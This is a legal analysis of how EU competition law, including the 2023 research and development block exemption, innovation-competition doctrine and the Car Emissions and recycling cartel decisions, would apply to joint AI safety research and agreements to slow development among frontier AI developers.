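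Suppose several large developers share the cost of a €5 million set of safety tests that each could afford alone. They might argue that none would have paid for the tests by itself, since all its competitors would benefit. This fits the logic of the counterfactual, but it is harder to prove than a lack of resources. Evidence that management had rejected an internal proposal for the tests before the talks began would help. If each developer already had a team working on similar tests, the agreement would look more like a way to save money by replacing several projects with one. It could still be lawful if the companies use the results separately and enough competition in research remains.

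### The overlap between safety and capability

These categories are hard to apply to AI mainly because safety research often affects what developers sell. Hua and Belfield call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, and argue that this makes cooperation feasible despite fierce rivalry. But it also makes cooperation legally harder. If customers choose between models partly on safety, then safety is an aspect of quality, and an agreement that weakens competition over it can fall within Article 101.

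Many projects described as safety research could have effects that customers notice:

| Research subject | Purpose in safety | Possible effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| How models represent concepts | Finding hidden goals | None in the short term |
| Detecting attempts to bypass safeguards | Preventing misuse | Fewer harmless requests refused by mistake |
| Following instructions reliably | Preventing unintended actions | Fewer errors in paid work |
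| Monitoring AI agents | Catching dangerous behaviour | Customers can delegate more tasks |

These effects are plausible inferences, and their size would vary by project. A commercial benefit does not make an agreement restrictive. Customers gain if cooperation produces a safer and more useful model than they would otherwise have had. They may lose if the developers would have competed to produce better versions, or if a shared method removes each developer's incentive to be safer than its rivals. Calling the research "non-commercial" does not show whether customers gain or lose.

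Developers can reduce the problem by studying a failure together and agreeing on how to measure it, while each company designs its own remedy. This would preserve more competition than developing a single remedy together, but it might be slower. If one developer has found a remedy that works and the others have not, keeping the work separate could leave some models less safe for longer.

Developers also need to revisit their assessment as the research progresses. Basic research may lead to a training method that reaches customers within months, and the developers can then no longer argue that their work is far from any product.

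## Conditions of the research and development block exemption

Developers who cannot show that their project leaves competition intact can turn to the block exemption in Regulation 2023/1066. The European Commission suggests in its Guidelines that companies may want to start with this exemption, because an agreement that meets the regulation's conditions is compatible with Article 101 whether or not it restricts competition.

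The block exemption sets conditions on the type of agreement, access to results and know-how, joint sales and market share, and it lists forbidden clauses. Partners must meet the market share condition when they make the agreement and, if they exploit the results jointly, again once the product has been on the market for seven years. They must meet the other conditions for as long as the agreement runs, so they can lose the exemption by adding a forbidden clause later.

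### Agreements the regulation covers

The European Commission defines research and development broadly in the regulation. The term includes theoretical analysis, experiments, technical testing and building facilities "up to demonstrator scale". For AI developers, this probably covers training an experimental model and attacking it to find weaknesses.

The regulation covers joint research and paid-for research, with or without joint exploitation of the results. Research is joint when the partners form one team, divide the tasks between them or hire a third party together, and paid-for when one company does the work while another only provides the money. The regulation also covers a later agreement between the same companies to exploit the results, as long as the original research agreement met the conditions. Decisions by trade bodies count as agreements, so a research programme run by the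 Frontier Model Forum could in principle qualify.

The research must concern a "contract product" or "contract technology", meaning a product or technology that arises from the project, or a product made with such a technology. It is unclear whether mutual evaluations like those of OpenAI and Anthropic meet this requirement. Testing counts as research, but two developers who only test each other's models and exchange the results may not create a product or technology. They would be more likely to meet the requirement if they built a new test together. However, the recitals extend the exemption to research that is "not yet targeted at a specific objective", which suggests a broad reading.

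The memorandum between renewable energy companies described earlier falls outside the regulation because it sets an agenda without starting a specific project. An agreement to pause development would also fall outside it, since the companies would not be doing research together.

Partners may license intellectual property to each other under the exemption if the licence is directly related to the research, necessary for it and not the main purpose of the agreement. Separate rules on technology transfer govern licences to outsiders.

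### Access to results and know-how

Under Article 3 of the regulation, the agreement must give every partner full access to the final results, both for further research and for exploitation. This includes any resulting patents, copyright and know-how. Access must begin as soon as the final results are available, which may be before the project ends. If one partner contributed more than another, it can charge for access, but the price must not be so high that it effectively prevents access.

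The requirement of full access to the results has two exceptions. Universities, research institutes and firms that sell research as a service may agree to use the results only for further research. Companies that divide the exploitation of the results between them, for instance by customer or field of use, may limit each other's access accordingly. In both cases, all parties keep the right to use the results for further research.

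If the partners will use the results separately, Article 4 requires the agreement to give each of them access to the others' existing know-how where it is indispensable for exploiting the results. "Know-how" means practical information that is secret, useful for making the product or applying the technology, and described well enough for someone to verify that it meets these criteria. The owner can again charge a fee, within the same limit.

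If a new safety method works only with a particular way of preparing training data, and one partner already has that technique, that partner must share it. It does not have to reveal everything it knows about training models. Frontier developers may find sharing such a technique harder to accept than sharing the results, because it could also improve a rival's products in other ways.

### Limits on joint exploitation

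Joint exploitation includes cases where the partners hire a third party to produce, sell or license the results, or divide that work among themselves. Article 5 allows it only for results that are indispensable for making the product or applying the technology and that are protected by intellectual property rights or count as know-how. Two developers would probably struggle to justify selling their chatbots together on the basis of a joint safety filter, since each can make a chatbot without it.

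If only some of the partners produce the product, they must fill orders from the others. This duty does not apply if the partners distribute the product jointly or have agreed that only the producers will distribute it.

### The 25% limit and how long the exemption lasts

When two or more partners compete, Article 6 limits their combined share of the relevant product and technology markets to 25% when they make the agreement. These are the markets for existing products and technologies that the results could improve, substitute or replace. For a safety method, they probably include the market for models as well as the market for safety tools, because a model built with the method is a contract product and would improve on existing models.

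For an agreement signed in January 2027, the partners would normally calculate their market shares from 2026 sales. If two developers jointly control a third company, each adds half of that company's share to its own. Gavin (2023), in *New Block Exemption For R&D Agreements*, expected market shares to be difficult to calculate accurately for new and emerging technologies.

When a company pays others to do research, the 25% limit applies to the combined market share of that company and all the companies with which it has research agreements on the same product or technology. For example, a developer with 12% of the market might pay two competitors, each with 8%, to work separately on the same filter. The two companies in each contract have a combined share of 20%, but all three together have 28%, so neither contract is exempt.

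No limit applies if the partners do not compete, which includes cases where only one of them sells something that the results could improve.

If the partners use the results separately, the exemption lasts for as long as the research does, even if their combined market share rises above 25%. If they exploit the results jointly, the exemption continues for seven years after they first put the resulting product or technology on the EU market, again regardless of their share. When a project produces products for separate markets, each product has its own seven-year period.

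After seven years, the exemption continues only while the partners' combined share is at most 25% of the market to which the new product belongs. If their share was within this limit when the seven years ended but later rises above it, they keep the exemption for the two calendar years after the year in which this first happened (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2023). According to Gavin, the 2010 regulation gave companies two extra years if their share stayed below 30% and only one if it went higher.

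The table shows how these rules would apply to two developers who set up a joint company to sell a safety filter.

| Time | Combined share | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of the agreement | 20% of the existing market | Yes |
| Third year of sales | 40% of the filter market | Yes, because shares do not matter in the first seven years |
| End of the seventh year | 24% of the filter market | Yes |
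| First calendar year above the limit | 28% of the filter market | Yes, and for the next two calendar years |
| Third calendar year after that | 28% of the filter market | No |

If their share had still been 40% at the end of the seventh year, the exemption would have ended immediately.

The regulation expires on 30 June 2035, so a product that reaches the market after June 2028 cannot have the full seven years of exemption under the current rules. The remaining time would depend on whatever replaces them.

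### Hardcore restrictions

A single hardcore restriction listed in Article 8 removes the exemption from the entire agreement, however small the companies are. This applies whether the agreement pursues the restriction directly or indirectly, alone or in combination with other factors under the partners' control. Developers who agreed on prices in a side letter would therefore lose the exemption even if their main contract contained no hardcore restriction.

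| Hardcore restriction | What partners may still do |
|---|---|
| Limiting a partner's other research, either in an unrelated field or, after the project ends, in the same or a connected field | Ban other research in the same or a connected field during the project |
| Limiting output or sales | Set production targets for joint production and sales targets for joint distribution or licensing; divide up exploitation; ban sales of competing products during joint exploitation |
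| Fixing prices or licence fees for third parties | Fix what immediate customers or licensees pay when a joint body or a shared agent distributes or licenses the results |
| Limiting the places or customers a partner may supply in response to unsolicited requests ("passive sales") | Give one partner an exclusive licence |
| Limiting efforts to win customers ("active sales") where no partner has exclusive rights | Reserve territories or customers exclusively for one partner when dividing up exploitation |
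| Requiring a partner to refuse customers who would resell the product elsewhere in the EU | No exception |
| Making it hard for users or resellers to buy from other resellers in the EU | No exception |

The exemption allows more exclusivity than the rules on ancillary restraints. The partners can bar each other from similar research until the project ends, and they do not have to show that the project needs the ban.

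The rule on passive sales could affect well-meant safety clauses. For example, two developers might jointly build a biology model and agree never to supply it to customers who fail a security check. This looks like a limit on passive sales, because the developers would have to refuse even customers who approached them. Each developer could still adopt this policy independently, or follow it where legislation requires it.

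The developers might also limit the fields in which each of them may exploit the model, for example to vaccine research. Under the recitals to the regulation, field-of-use restrictions do not count as restrictions on customers, territory, output or sales. But an agreement might not qualify for the exemption if its limit was a field-of-use restriction in name only and in practice excluded a group of customers.

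### Excluded clauses

Article 9 is milder. It denies the exemption to two types of clause, but the rest of the agreement remains exempt if the clause can be severed from it and the other conditions are met. An excluded clause is not presumed illegal, but the companies have to assess it individually.

One type of excluded restriction is a promise not to challenge intellectual property rights. After the research ends, this covers the validity of rights that the partners hold in the EU and that are relevant to the research. After the agreement expires, it also covers rights protecting the results. Research partners may be well placed to notice a patent office's mistake, and the Commission does not want them to stay silent about it. The contract may still let one partner terminate the agreement if the other brings a challenge.

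The other type is a promise not to license outsiders to make the product or use the technology. The exemption excludes this promise only if none of the partners exploits the results in the EU by supplying third parties. If two developers kept a safety method for internal use and agreed to license nobody, the exemption would not cover that clause. It probably would cover the clause if one of them sold models built with the method in the EU. The Commission can still withdraw the exemption in individual cases.

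### A worked example: resistance to jailbreaks

Developers C and D from the earlier example have 12% and 8% of revenue in a hypothetical market for model access. They want to make models more resistant to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They agree on the following terms:

1. A joint team will work on the method for 18 months.
2. Both developers will receive all resulting code, data and patents as soon as these are ready.
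3. Each will share any existing know-how that the other needs to use the method, for a modest fee.
4. Each will build the method into its own models and decide separately how to sell them.
5. Neither will do other research on jailbreaks until the project ends.
6. Neither will ever challenge the other's patents relating to the method.

The project is joint research into a new technology, so the regulation covers it. Terms 2 and 3 meet the requirements on results and know-how. The limits on joint exploitation do not apply, because C and D will use the method separately.

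C and D have a combined 20% share of model access, which is within the 25% limit. They also need to check whether anyone sells or licenses jailbreak defences separately. If there is such a market and their combined share of it is above 25%, the agreement is not exempt, however small their share of model access.

None of the terms is a hardcore restriction. Term 5 would be one if it continued after the project. Term 6 is an excluded clause, so C and D must assess it separately or delete it. Because the research can go ahead without term 6, it is severable and the other five terms are exempt. They remain exempt even if C and D's combined share reaches 35% during the 18 months.

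If A, which has 35% of the market, signs the same contract with C, their combined share is 47%, so the exemption is unavailable. They cannot avoid the limit by claiming that the method serves an entirely new demand, because both already sell models that it would improve. Paying C to do all the research would not help either, because both companies' shares would still count.

A could work with a university that sells no models, and no share limit would apply. But if A and C commissioned the university together, the limit would apply, because research that companies jointly entrust to a third party counts as joint research.

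### Three clauses that would fail

C and D have a sound agreement, but they could easily lose the exemption by adding terms that seem sensible for safety.

**Keeping results from one partner.** C worries that D has poor security and might leak the attacks used to develop the method, so it proposes to give D the finished filter but not the code and data behind it. D would lack full access to the results, so the whole agreement would lose the exemption, even though secrecy is not a listed hardcore restriction. Article 3 has no exception for dangerous information. C could probably require D to store the material securely and limit access to certain employees, provided D can still use it for research and in its products.

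The developers fear that more research on jailbreaks will produce new attacks, so they agree to stop all such work, including independent work, for two years after the method is finished. This is a hardcore restriction, and a shorter ban would be one too, because Article 8 sets no minimum length. They could instead agree on how to store and report dangerous findings, which would leave both free to continue the research.

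**Setting a joint release date.** C and D agree that neither will sell a model with the new method before 1 September, so that neither feels pressure to rush its testing. The regulation does not mention release dates, but a promise not to sell before a certain day appears to be a limit on sales. None of the exceptions seems to fit, because the developers sell their models separately. A joint company that sold the method as a service would be different, since it would have to choose a launch date for its own product.

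Two developers that agree on a release date for their products can risk more than losing the exemption. The European Commission gives preventing or delaying the market entry of products as an example of how companies may use a research agreement to restrict competition by object. A short delay before publishing a description of an attack, so that both developers can first protect their models, is probably less risky. It holds back information that could help attackers, and both companies can sell their products in the meantime.

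### Agreements that do not qualify

If the companies exceed the market share limit or miss another condition of the exemption, they have to assess the agreement individually under Article 101(1) and (3). The agreement is not unlawful merely because the exemption does not apply.

A and C fail the exemption's conditions only because of their size, so their terms may still be reasonable. An agreement with a hardcore restriction has much poorer prospects, because the Commission considers such restrictions unlikely to be indispensable under paragraph 3.

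Large developers can rely less on the Guidelines than before. The 2011 version stated that a research agreement would not normally have restrictive effects if the partners could not do the research independently. Bristows' *The new EU R&D block exemption and guidelines* describes the 2023 wording as more cautious and argues that such changes may have increased legal uncertainty.

The Commission's example of the two vehicle-component makers is somewhat encouraging for A and C, because the Commission thought the project would probably satisfy paragraph 3 even if it restricted competition. Developing a fuel-saving component sooner was an objective benefit. The companies plausibly needed to combine their research to achieve this, and competition from three other manufacturers meant customers would likely benefit.

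A and C could similarly argue that together they would produce a better jailbreak defence, or produce it sooner. The money saved by closing one of their research teams would not be enough on its own. The Commission counts such savings only if customers are also likely to gain, because the product arrives earlier or the research is more likely to succeed. The companies' case would be stronger if, for example, A had more computing power and C knew more about how attackers work, since customers are more likely to benefit when the companies' strengths differ.

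A and C's market power is a disadvantage, since the Commission expects companies with more market power to pass on less of the benefit. They could also point to the money they put at risk. The Commission considers investments that companies cannot recover if a project fails, and it may accept a restriction for as long as they need to earn that money back.

Term 5 would probably be the hardest to defend. C and D can ban other jailbreak research during their project without giving a reason, but A and C would have to show that their project needs the ban. The ban would limit A and C, which together account for almost half the market, to one line of jailbreak research for 18 months. They would have a much better case if they dropped it.

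## Competition in innovation and the counting of rival research efforts

A ban on other jailbreak research could harm customers even if nobody yet sold a jailbreak defence, because they would lose whatever A and C might have invented separately. Competition in innovation is rivalry between research efforts aimed at products or technologies that do not yet have a market. An agreement can restrict it by slowing research, or by reducing the quality and variety of future products.

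Market shares cannot measure competition in innovation, because products not yet on the market have no sales and sales of existing products can be a poor guide to research. A company with a third of the chatbot market may have nobody working on a particular safety problem, while a start-up with no revenue may have the best team. Early research may also contribute to several products, so there may be no single market to examine.

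American authorities have dealt with this by defining "innovation markets". *Innovation Markets*, a chapter on American antitrust law, defines such a market as research directed at particular new or improved goods or processes, plus the close substitutes for that research. In 1993 the Department of Justice opposed a merger between the world's two largest makers of medium and heavy automatic transmissions, General Motors' Allison division and ZF Friedrichshafen. *The Misapplication Of The Innovation Market Approach To Merger Analysis* says the department alleged harm to worldwide innovation in transmissions and treated the companies' factories as specialised assets. Large clusters of chips might be the equivalent assets in AI.

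### What makes a research effort a rival

Under its 2023 Guidelines, the European Commission assesses early research by its nature and scope, the aims of the different lines of work, the specialisation of the teams and the results of past work. It may also look at research spending, patents or patent citations. Patents are probably less useful in AI, where developers keep many methods secret and publish others freely.

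The European Commission's draft Guidelines of March 2022 contain more detailed criteria. The draft has no legal force, but its criteria are a useful list of evidence to collect. The right-hand column below applies them to AI by inference.

| Criterion | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|
| Same aim, or a likely substitute for the result | Research agendas and publications |
| Size, stage and timing | Number of researchers, experiments completed, expected release |
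| Money and staff | Budgets, funding and hiring |
| Specialised assets and know-how | Computing power, access to the inner workings of capable models |
| Previous research | Earlier methods that worked |
| Ability and likelihood of exploiting the results in the EU | Sales, licences or open release there |

The criteria establish whether the other effort puts real pressure on the partners. In the Commission's example, a project six to eight years from the market may not be comparable with one that is a year away. AI developers release new models so often that a much shorter gap could matter. Under the draft, a company that had not started research could also count if it was able and likely to start independently.

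### Dow/DuPont

The Commission's best-known decision on competition in innovation concerned a merger between two American chemical companies, Dow and DuPont. It approved the merger in March 2017 on condition that DuPont sell a large part of its pesticide business, including most of its global research organisation.

Only five companies, including Dow and DuPont, researched and sold pesticides worldwide. In reviewing their merger, the Commission identified "innovation spaces", which grouped the crops and pests that companies targeted in their research. It could then compare research efforts without waiting to see which products would result. It also looked at innovation across the whole industry, relying on patents and internal documents. It found specific evidence that the merged company would have spent less on developing new products than the two would have spent separately.

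The legal scholar Nicolas Petit argued in 2017 that this was a novel theory of harm, because the Commission objected to a general loss of innovation and not only to the loss of identifiable products. The economists Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti, who worked for the Commission, had published a model in which a merger weakens the incentive to innovate, since each partner's invention would take sales from the other. The economists Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo replied in 2018 that this result depended on the assumed returns to research. If concentrating money on one project raises its chance of success enough, a merged company may innovate more by avoiding duplication.

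Predictions of this kind are difficult in any industry. Cornerstone Research's *Innovation in Merger Control* (2023) points out that an authority must understand how competition in future product markets will develop before it can judge how a merger affects the incentive to innovate. The decision is also only a partial guide to research agreements, because a merger permanently joins two companies, while research partners may keep their own teams and compete again when the project ends.

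### The abandoned three-efforts test

The block exemption's 25% cap applies only to partners that are actual or potential competitors in existing products or technologies. The European Commission's *Explanatory Note on the Main Changes Proposed* (2023) reports concerns that the exemption might not sufficiently protect competition in innovation where the cap does not apply.

Under the Commission's 2022 draft, companies competing in innovation would have qualified for the exemption only if at least three comparable research efforts by independent third parties existed besides their own. A project aimed at both a new product and a new technology would have needed three rival efforts for each.

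American authorities had used a similar number. Under their guidelines of April 2000, they would not challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independently controlled efforts remained, according to Competition Policy International (2021). With fewer than three, a collaboration was not automatically illegal but might face a challenge. (The authorities withdrew these guidelines in December 2024.)

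The Commission's proposal attracted heavy criticism. VBB reports that opponents considered the test unworkable because companies often don't know what their competitors are researching. Bristows calls the test the Commission's most controversial proposal and argues that it would have significantly reduced legal certainty. The Commission extended the old regulation by six months, partly to consider the feedback, and left the test out of the final version.

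The objection about secrecy is strong in AI. A developer can read its rivals' papers and try their products, but it cannot see their unpublished safety work. Asking them about it could create another problem, since research plans may be commercially sensitive. Companies still need this information even though the test was removed, because under the final Guidelines harm is generally unlikely if "a sufficient number" of third parties have competing projects. The Guidelines do not specify how many, which makes the rule more flexible than the earlier test but leaves companies without a number to rely on.

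Britain's block exemption still requires companies that compete in innovation to show either three comparable research efforts or three third parties able to undertake equivalent research, according to Bristows. Some safety projects could therefore qualify for exemption in the EU but not in Britain. VBB warns that the British rules matter for agreements that involve companies based in Britain or affect the British market. Google DeepMind is based in London.

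### Withdrawal of the exemption

Instead of the test, the Commission relies on its power to withdraw the exemption from an individual agreement. It reasons in the recitals to the regulation that agreements between companies that do not compete in existing products will eliminate effective competition in innovation only in exceptional circumstances. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* notes that the previous regulation already mentioned the withdrawal power in its recitals, whereas the current one gives it separate articles.

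The regulation lists five situations in which the Commission may use this power, though it can also act in others:

- The agreement substantially limits other companies' ability to do research in related fields, for instance because research capacity is scarce.
- It substantially limits their access to the market for the resulting products.
- The partners fail to exploit the results without a valid reason.
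- The resulting products face no effective competition.
- The agreement would substantially restrict competition in innovation.

The last of these was missing from the 2022 draft, presumably because the three-efforts test would have covered it. The first could matter for AI if the partners reserved most of the available computing power or employed most of the few specialists in a field.

The Commission can withdraw the exemption on its own initiative or after a complaint. It must show that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions in Article 101(3), which reverses the usual burden of proof. National competition authorities can also withdraw the exemption, but only for their own territory and only if that territory is a distinct geographic market. National courts cannot withdraw it, as the Commission explained in its draft.

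Withdrawal applies only to the future, so the agreement stays exempt for the period before it. But the Commission may combine withdrawal with a finding of infringement, order the companies to end the infringement, and impose other remedies. It has seldom used its power to withdraw an exemption. The Guidelines cite two decisions, from 1991 and 1992, on cars and ice cream.

The Guidelines illustrate how withdrawal might work. Two companies have each built a prototype of a new electronic component that would meet an entirely new demand. Each expects to launch in about 18 months, and nobody else is developing a substitute. They agree to develop only the first company's prototype, which they hope to launch in less than a year, and then to sell the component separately. The regulation exempts the agreement whatever the companies' market shares. But the Commission would probably withdraw the exemption,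 because the time saved is unlikely to make up for the loss of the second prototype.

### How many frontier efforts are there?

The number of rival efforts in AI depends on what the partners are researching. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the developers behind the planned Standards Authority, agreed on a joint research project in late 2026. The table gives a rough count of the efforts that would remain outside that project. No authority has made such a count, and much of the evidence is confidential.

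| Subject of the project | Efforts that probably count | Efforts that might count |
|---|---|---|
| General frontier models | Meta and SpaceX | Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba; Mistral in France |
| A technique for finding hidden goals in models | Several specialised firms and university groups | Other model developers, if they have comparable teams |
| Automated AI research | None that outsiders can confirm | Meta, SpaceX, Chinese developers and specialised start-ups |

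**General frontier models.** The project would fail a three-efforts test if only Meta and SpaceX counted, but would pass if at least one Chinese developer also counted. In practice, the 25% cap would apply first because the three companies already sell competing models. The count would matter if they exceeded the cap and had to assess the project individually.

A single safety technique may have more rivals, because a small team can study open-weight models without training its own. Apollo Research, one of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, could count as a rival even though it sells no frontier model. The number falls sharply if the technique has to work on the most capable proprietary models and their developers refuse outsiders access. A university could still count if it licensed its method to companies, since the draft criteria include indirect exploitation of the results.

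Automated AI research means using AI systems to design and run the experiments that improve AI. It is the hardest of the three to count because developers can use such systems internally without selling them, so there may be no sales or product to examine. OpenAI said in 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Start-ups also work on this, such as Sakana AI in Tokyo, which introduced a system in 2024 that wrote whole machine-learning papers. But a start-up that depends on another company's model and has little computing power may not be a comparable rival.

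A joint project could also do the most damage to competition here. If two of the three leading developers were close to a working system and one gave up its own to join the other's, the case would resemble the Commission's component example. The developers might reply that a race to automate AI research is dangerous and that slowing it down benefits everyone, but they would have to make that argument under Article 101(3).

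### Chinese and open-weight developers

Whether a developer counts as a rival depends less on its nationality than on its resources, how far behind it is, and whether its results are likely to reach the EU. A Chinese developer that releases its model's weights can meet the last condition without a European office, because companies in the EU can run the model themselves, but one that serves only customers in China probably cannot.

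American export controls on chips may weaken the case for counting Chinese developers as rivals in projects that need a lot of computing power. The controls matter less for a safety technique that researchers can test on smaller models.

An authority would also have to distinguish rival products from rival research. A company that trains its model largely on the outputs of American models may sell a good substitute for them and still contribute little independent research. Its market share could therefore overstate its importance when the authority counts rival research efforts.

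### A single project for all leading developers

If Meta and SpaceX joined the other three in one safety project, the remaining efforts might be Chinese, academic or much smaller. The agreement would not be automatically illegal, but its effect would depend heavily on whether the five companies kept their own research teams. The project could add a sixth effort if they all did, but would reduce five efforts to one if they all closed their teams. The companies would then struggle to meet the condition in Article 101(3) that an agreement must not enable them to eliminate competition. The Commission applies this condition to innovation as well as to existing products.

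The best argument for pooling research is that the five developers may be doing the same work. Safety researchers and computing power are scarce, and a method that only one developer has does not make the others' models safer. The argument against pooling is that nobody knows which approach will solve an open problem, so a joint team that chooses one too early could fail where a rival would have succeeded.

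A calculation with invented numbers shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of solving a problem within three years, while a joint project that replaced their separate efforts would have a 40% chance.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer has a solution | Chance that a given developer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and independent approaches, results kept secret | 67% | 20% |
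| Separate and independent approaches, results shared | 67% | 67% |
| All five try the same approach and succeed or fail together | 20% | 20% |
| One joint project | 40% | 40% |

If five developers try independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Pooling their research is clearly better than having all five pursue the same approach separately. Compared with independent approaches whose results stay secret, pooling makes it less likely that anyone finds a solution, but more likely that any given developer has one.

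Separate research with shared results does best in this example. It would also restrict competition less than a joint project, so the five developers would find it hard to argue that closing their own projects was indispensable. A developer may spend less on research if it will receive everyone else's results anyway, but each developer's chance of success would have to fall from 20% to below 10% before the joint project became the better option.

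The developers could also each take a different approach within a joint project. This would preserve variety and avoid duplication, but no two developers would be competing to make the same approach work. Whatever the contract says, an authority should look at staffing and budgets, because a company can formally keep its own team while moving its best researchers to the joint one.

Closing a team may be irreversible. If companies abandon projects that they cannot revive, the Commission judges that step only on the facts at the time. An agreement that was lawful because enough rivals existed therefore remains lawful in this respect even if all the rivals later fail. AI changes so quickly that the count of rivals could be out of date within a year, leaving the five as the only source of a safety method.

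## Agreements to limit or slow technical development

Companies can also weaken competition in innovation without doing joint research, by agreeing how far or how fast each will develop its own technology. Article 101(1)(b) lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as an example of prohibited conduct.

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for slower progress in AI. The legality of an agreement between them to slow down would depend largely on whether it restricted competition by object. If it did, nobody would have to show that customers received worse models.

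### The test for a restriction by object

The Court of Justice of the EU's *European Superleague Company* (2023) sets out the test in full. The case concerned rules that allowed FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, to block new competitions between clubs. According to the judgment, an authority examines the object of an agreement first and turns to its effects only if the object is not anti-competitive. The Court interprets the concept strictly. It covers only coordination that reveals "a sufficient degree of harm to competition" by its very nature, which an authority must establish from three elements:

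1. the content of the agreement;
2. its economic and legal context, including the nature of the products and how the market really works;
3. its objectives, meaning the aims it objectively pursues "from a competition standpoint".

The third element does not refer to the companies' motives. The Court held that it is "not decisive" that companies had no intention of restricting competition or that they pursued legitimate objectives. It cited its 2008 judgment on Irish beef processors, who had agreed to cut excess capacity to rescue their industry. Their agreement still had an anti-competitive object.

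FIFA and UEFA lost on similar grounds. The Court accepted that football may need rules for approving new competitions. But FIFA and UEFA organise competitions themselves, and their rules let them approve or reject rivals without transparent and objective criteria.

According to the European Commission's Guidelines, an authority can identify a restriction by object either from solid experience that agreements of this kind are harmful or by inferring the harm from the specific characteristics of the agreement. The Commission may therefore condemn a type of agreement it has never dealt with before. Companies can point to benefits for competition as part of the context, but these must be proven, specific to the agreement and significant enough to cast doubt on whether it is harmful.

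A judgment from April 2026 may have given companies more room to make this argument. During the pandemic, Portuguese football clubs announced that none of them would hire a player who ended his contract because of Covid-19 (Court of Justice of the EU, *CD Tondela and Others*, 2026). The Portuguese competition authority treated this as a restriction by object. According to Garrigues' *The EU Court of Justice provides landmark guidance on no-poach agreements*, the Court said that no-poach agreements can restrict competition by object, but that their context and objectives may justify a different conclusion. According to PwC's *Prohibition of poaching players during the COVID-19 might not impair sporting competition*, the clubs' aim was objectively favourable to competition, because stable teams would help if the season resumed. The Court left the outcome to the national court.

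Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. De Bandt's *CD Tondela (C-133/24)* suggests that even an agreement with an anti-competitive object may be compatible with Article 101 if it also has a pro-competitive objective linked to its context. The commentary *Tondela Ruling* (2026) objects that the law now prohibits cartels "except if they are benign cartels". The law firm Ashurst concludes more cautiously that the more obviously harmful a restriction is, the less an authority has to examine its context.

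### The *Car Emissions* decision

The closest precedent for an agreement to slow AI development is a cartel among German carmakers, for which the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million on 8 July 2021. According to the Commission's press release, *Antitrust*, this was the first time it had found that collusion on technical development amounted to a cartel.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Carmakers can remove them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Carmakers therefore had to weigh cleaner exhaust against space in the car and convenience for the driver.

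Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed AdBlue emissions-cleaning technology at regular technical meetings. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption and exchanged sensitive information on all these points. Each company then knew that the others were unlikely to offer much cleaner cars or much longer refill intervals.

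The Commission objected that the companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required and avoided competing to do so. This infringed Article 101 whether or not they broke any environmental rule. The Commission did not examine whether their cars met EU emission standards, and it found no sign that they had coordinated the illegal devices used to cheat emissions tests. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the decision was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong".

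| Company | Fine | Reason for the reduction, besides settlement and novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | None | Revealed the cartel, avoiding a fine of about €727 million |
| Volkswagen group | €502 million | 45% off for helping to prove the cartel |
| BMW | €373 million | None |

All three qualified for a 10% reduction because they settled, and a 20% reduction because the Commission had never before based a cartel decision solely on a restriction of technical development. Now that the precedent exists, developers are unlikely to get the 20% reduction.

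According to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, its tanks were well above the agreed sizes, most of its vehicles had two, and the Commission recognised this in its decision. But Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that ignoring an agreement is no defence to a restriction by object. An AI developer that agreed to slow down but quietly carried on at full speed could still be fined.

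### The cooperation that the Commission accepted

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent a letter listing eight parts of the carmakers' cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives reasons for each. It may be the most useful document for AI developers who want to know where technical talks become illegal, though it is not a formal decision. The right-hand column below suggests AI equivalents.

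| What the carmakers did | Why it was acceptable | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company supplied the data for its own cars | Shared testing software that each developer configures |
| Focused joint development on liquid AdBlue systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies | Joint work on one safety method |
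| Standardised the opening of the AdBlue tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | A common format for safety reports |
| Wrote joint specifications for parts | These were minimum requirements that each company could exceed | Minimum tests before release |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could supply all cars with one product | Common requirements for outside test providers |
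| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Customers were unlikely to choose a car because of them | A standard warning to users |
| Discussed a network of refill points | Cars needed it, and the companies shared only anonymous, aggregated data | Planning shared testing facilities |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They were only trying to influence legislation | Joint lobbying for a legal speed limit |

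The companies could agree on a minimum quality for parts because each was free to exceed it, but their agreement on tank sizes and refill ranges reduced each company's incentive to do better. The Commission dropped its case about filters for petrol engines because it had too little evidence, so that part of the investigation does not show whether such cooperation is lawful.

### The recycling cartel

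Companies can also hold back technical progress by agreeing not to tell customers about it. On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their trade association, ACEA, about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Bird & Bird's *EU – How could this happen?* reports that Britain's competition authority imposed fines of £78 million the same day for the same practice, and notes that the industry was known for strong compliance procedures.

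The manufacturers agreed not to promote how much of an old car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled material their new cars contained. They also coordinated their behaviour towards the companies that dismantle old cars. Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA* reports that the Commission believed they wanted to stop buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which could reduce the pressure on manufacturers to do more than the law required. ACEA facilitated the agreement. Mercedes-Benz escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, and all the companies settled, according to Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel*.

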